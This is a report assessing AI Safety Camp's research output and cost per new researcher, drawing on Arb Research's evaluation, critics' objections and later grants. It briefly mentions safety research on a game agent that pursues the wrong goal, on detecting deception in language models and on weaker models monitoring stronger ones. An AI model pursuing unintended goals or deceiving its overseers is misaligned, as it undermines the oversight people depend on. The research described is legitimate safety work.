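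## What have these teams produced, and is the research good enough?

Most AI Safety Camp participants are trying research for the first time, so the organisers care more about participants' later careers than about their projects. They commissioned Arb Research to estimate how many people do AI safety research who would not have done so without the camp. Holton, who had no previous connection with the camp, led the work and published it in January 2024.

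### What does a new researcher cost?

Arb looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, which were all held online and long enough ago for later work to have appeared. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or anything that grew out of it. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field and might have published without the camp. Excluding them, Arb found eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career direction.

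Arb also surveyed participants from every edition and got replies from 24, about a tenth of them. Four called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. Holton trusted the survey less than the tracking because people with strong opinions are more likely to reply. He guessed that 5% to 10% of future participants would become researchers because of the camp. On the most cautious reading of the survey, the camp changed the course of only the four people who called it pivotal, or 1.6% of the 249 participants.

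The cost calculation is simple:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants × share who become counterfactual researchers)

Arb assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The $12,000 to $30,000 range in its summary leaves out the best and worst of its four results. The bottom row below applies the 1.6% rate to the same budgets.

| Share who become counterfactual researchers | Budget of $60,000 | Budget of $300,000 |
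|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

For comparison, Arb estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker that supported early editions of the camp, paid about $53,000 for one person's training in AI safety for a year.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because the tracking found eight plausible cases in just three editions. The left-hand column is closer to what the camp has been spending. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for up to $300,000 for the 2026 edition and raised $45,115. The camp therefore looks cheap in cash terms, even if it converts very few people.

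Much of the work doesn't appear in the budget, however. AI Safety Camp had to freeze a year's salary for three staff in 2023, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the next edition as volunteers. Participants get a small stipend at most. In the same winter, MATS paid its 63 scholars $30 an hour, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. At that rate, ten hours a week for twelve weeks would cost $3,600 per participant, which would add $36,000 to $72,000 per new researcher at Holton's conversion rates. Participants learn something in those hours, so not all of this is a loss. But the cost to donors is low partly because participants work for little or no pay.

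Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the camp's 2021–22 edition and later co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the camp achieved less than MATS but cost about a fiftieth as much, and so was clearly worth continuing. This was a personal opinion that Hobbhahn had not researched. If the ratio is right, the camp gives better value per dollar as long as it achieves more than 2% of what MATS does, which is an easy test to pass. Value per dollar matters most to a donor who is short of money, and less to a talented newcomer who could get into either programme.

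Arb's independence is also open to question. The camp paid for the assessment, both of Arb's directors are alumni, and the organisers could comment before publication. One of the directors, Gavin Leech, appears in Arb's report as a typical researcher produced by the camp. Ellen accepted that these were reasons to be somewhat sceptical of the findings. In Arb's favour, Holton published the unflattering 1.6% figure and acknowledged making no attempt to judge the quality of anyone's research.

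### Few papers, and a few successful alumni

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thought that leaving out quality made the assessment much less useful. Kwa argued that a few people produce most of the value in research, so an evaluator should add up the value of the work rather than count researchers. When AI Safety Camp appealed for donations, Kwa thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing. Linsefors made her case for an open call in reply to Kwa's criticism.

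Kwa then looked at the camp's own list of papers. Only two dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Kwa counted 52 participants in the camp's last edition and thought two papers was a poor result for a program of that size.

Lucius Bushnaq, a 2022 participant who worked at Apollo Research and had just given the camp €5,000, pointed out that the list had only eight papers in total, so the rate had hardly dropped since 2018. Kwa accepted that the early camps had been good. Linsefors said that most of the value came from what participants learned, and that the list left out everything alumni published afterwards. Ellen added that the organisers had never aimed for prestigious venues and that the camp had about fifty outputs, counting blog posts. Kwa answered that peer review at least checks that work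 is new, clearly written and above some minimum standard.

Bushnaq's reply addresses the charge of decline, but eight papers in nearly six years is not many. The list was incomplete, however. A month before Kwa wrote, a team from the 2023 edition had released a paper on how transformers, the kind of network behind language models, learn to solve mazes. Good papers can also take years. One team at the first camp, in 2018, studied how reinforcement learning behaves when the environment can predict the learner's choices. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021 and selected it for a spotlight presentation.

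The best-known paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, came from a 2021 team and appeared at ICML, another leading conference, in 2022. In one experiment, the researchers trained an AI system on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right. This is still a standard example of a capable system pursuing the wrong goal. It shows that peer-led teams can do excellent research, though they haven't done it often.

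Linsefors agreed with Kwa that a few people matter most, and said that having no very successful alumni would count heavily against the camp. The camp does have some alumni who fit that description. Bushnaq thought there was a good chance of never having become a safety researcher without the camp, and that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended one. By early 2025, the positions listed by AI Safety Camp included 29 jobs and founding roles at ten organisations. The organisers don't regard every job as a success, and consider those at OpenAI net harmful.

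Linsefors was less sure how many of these people would have succeeded anyway. She had asked Arb to put this question to the most successful alumni for a second report. Their answers would be more useful than another count of jobs, although people are not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise.

### The soft-optimisation project

Kwa had closely read one of the camp's outputs, a 2023 report on soft optimisation, which means limiting how hard an AI system pursues an imperfect measure of what people want, much as Farid proposed to limit the number of plans the system searched. Kwa had spent nine person-weeks writing a post on a related subject and thought it wasn't quite good enough to publish. The team's report seemed slightly shorter and worse to Kwa, yet it had taken 24 person-weeks (assuming four people worked half-time for twelve weeks), plus some time from Jeremy Gillen,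 a more experienced researcher.

A member of the team, having worked about ten hours a week, thought 12 to 15 person-weeks was more accurate. Four people working at that rate for twelve weeks would total 480 hours, or 12 full-time weeks. On these figures, the team took between a third and two-thirds longer than Kwa, rather than nearly three times as long. The member also said that they were beginners and spent much of the time learning the subject.

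The correction makes the team look reasonably efficient for beginners, but it does not affect Kwa's judgement of the result. If Kwa is right about the quality, the report alone was not worth three months of four people's evenings, and the project was worthwhile only if the team members went on to do better work.

Benjamin Kolb joined a 2024 team designing AI agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum, then led a 2025 project testing quantilisation. In this method, a system starts from the actions that a trusted policy might take and chooses at random among the best few per cent, instead of always taking the best. Researchers had discussed the idea for years but rarely tried it. According to AI Safety Camp, the team's versions beat the usual method, which penalises a system for straying too far from the trusted policy. The team tested them in two settings, one of them with language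 models.

The team had trouble finding suitable tests and settled on one for each setting, so the result is preliminary. It is still much more useful than a beginners' report, and Kolb reached that level in two years. One success picked out afterwards is weak evidence about the other participants, but it is a fair example of what the organisers hope for.

### Did the projects get worse?

Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the LTFF, felt good about the fund's past grants to it but doubted that its earlier record was still relevant. By the time of the assessment, apparently of the 2023 edition, the camp was relying more heavily on research leads, so Habryka mainly judged the leads and the teams they had formed. Almost none of the leads or their research directions seemed exciting to Habryka, and the leads seemed much weaker than in earlier years. Habryka considered funding only the promising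 teams but recommended against a grant because there were so few of them.

This is a serious objection to relying on Arb's figures. Arb tracked people from editions that ended before the camp let people apply to be leads, and a programme that chooses its leads differently may get different results. Still, Habryka gave an overall impression and did not assess each project. Bushnaq glanced at the 2024 projects and thought they looked no worse on average than those of 2022, which was surprising because established mentors had proposed the earlier ones. Habryka and Bushnaq were judging different editions, and neither had waited for the results.

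Critics also worried about Ellen's influence. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in all areas, safe in the long run, and so accepts only projects that aim to stop or restrict AI development. Kwa and Habryka considered the arguments for this view unsound or impossible to follow, and Kwa questioned whether Ellen could tell good research from bad. Ellen replied that critics were relying on first impressions and hadn't said where the reasoning failed, but admitted sharing some posts before they were clear enough.

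Linsefors said that each organiser accepted projects independently, that most projects were in her own part of the programme, and that Ellen had accepted none that Linsefors would have rejected. Ellen's views therefore probably had little effect on the technical projects, though Linsefors has since stopped organising.

Recruitment is harder to judge. Habryka had heard three or four conversations in which people hesitated to apply, or discussed others hesitating, because of Ellen. Yet the 2024 edition had 159 participants, more than any earlier edition, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. Some of the strongest candidates may still have stayed away.

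### Results since 2024

The 2024 edition, which was under way during this argument, produced the kind of paper Kwa had looked for. Domenic Rosati's team worked on preventing people from retraining a language model to do harm. Their method scrambles the information inside the model that it would need for harmful answers, so retraining can't easily restore it. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its main conference later that year. The team had senior help, since the paper's authors include Hassan Sajjad and Frank Rudzicz, both professors at Dalhousie University.

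The results of the 2025 edition are mixed. One team spent about six weeks testing whether a simple classifier could detect deception from a language model's internal activity. The classifier did about as well as a second language model acting as judge, and Apollo Research reached a similar result at about the same time. The team's work was evidently competent, but the field would have learned more from a question nobody else was answering. Another team examined the errors of a popular interpretability tool, got inconclusive results from one experiment and got stuck on another. A third team compared recordings of brain activity with GPT-2's internal activity, found only small correlations and said they needed further checking.

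Abram Demski, who had posted MIRI's guide for groups without a senior mentor, led one of the 2025 projects. Demski gave a talk most weeks and met individually with each of the four participants, two of whom became co-authors of Demski's paper. Few MATS fellows could expect much more attention. Because the camp's best recent work involved Rosati's professors as well as Demski, it is weak evidence for what teams can do without experienced people.

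The camp also appears to train some of its own leads. Ihor Kendiukhov, who led a 2026 project on weaker models monitoring stronger ones, was a team member in 2025. His 2025 team found that larger language models update their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs given new evidence. That team's lead, Sohaib Imran, had been on a team in 2023. The 2026 edition ended only in April, so it's too soon to judge it by its papers if they take as long as some earlier ones did.

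SPAR reports a stronger publication record. It says that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, and that ICML and NeurIPS have accepted some of the work. These claims are less impressive than they sound, because anyone can post a preprint and both conferences have workshops that are easier to get into than the main programme.

Some SPAR projects also have experienced researchers in charge. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent AI from causing extreme suffering, led three projects with 15 mentees in the first half of 2026. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) expects all three to lead to publications. One tries to improve inoculation prompting, a technique in which researchers ask a model for an unwanted behaviour during training so that it's less likely to show the behaviour when nobody asks. The projects fit closely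 with CLR's own research, so mentees started with questions that specialists already wanted answered.

Kairos (2026) identified about 80 people who had moved into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff checked each case by hand. The search probably missed some people, and Kairos defined relevant organisations fairly strictly. But the figure also covers its support for university groups, and Kairos doesn't say how many of the 80 came through SPAR or how many participants it searched for. Kairos believes its programmes were mainly responsible for a large fraction of the moves, partly because many of these people had been involved in no other AI safety programme. Without a comparison group, nobody can turn the 80 into a conversion rate like Arb's.

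SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support newer and less experienced mentors, which suggests it doesn't think near-peer mentors are enough on their own. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, for all its programmes over two years. AI Safety Camp's appeal for 2026 raised less than $50,000.

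### Where the follow-on money went

Some AISC projects have been much more successful at raising money than the camp itself. By early 2025, eleven of them had received a total of about $1.4 million in later grants. The median project received $30,000, but two projects together received $899,000, or 65% of the total. This fits Kwa's argument that a few cases account for most of the value, and it makes an average over all the camp's projects misleading.

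The two projects that raised the most money both date from after 2021, when Habryka thought the camp was getting worse. The larger one, from the 2023 edition, developed policy proposals for high-risk AI and received $594,000 from four funders. It seems to have grown into AI Standards Lab, which helps write technical standards for AI. Ariel Gil, who works there, estimated in January 2025 that the European standards then close to completion would be a lot weaker without the camp. This is an insider's opinion, though the four funders did think the work was worth paying for.

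The other project developed the argument that AGI is inherently unsafe, which Ellen supports and Habryka rejects. It received $305,000 in two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Funders award grants based on what they hope a project will achieve, so the funding doesn't establish whether the argument is sound. It does show that experienced grantmakers disagree sharply about which of the camp's projects are worth pursuing.

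Neither project was aimed mainly at a machine-learning conference, so Kwa's count of papers would not have included either. If AI Standards Lab is as useful as Gil thinks, that one project may have justified several years of the camp, since its grants alone came to about ten times the cost of a low-budget edition.
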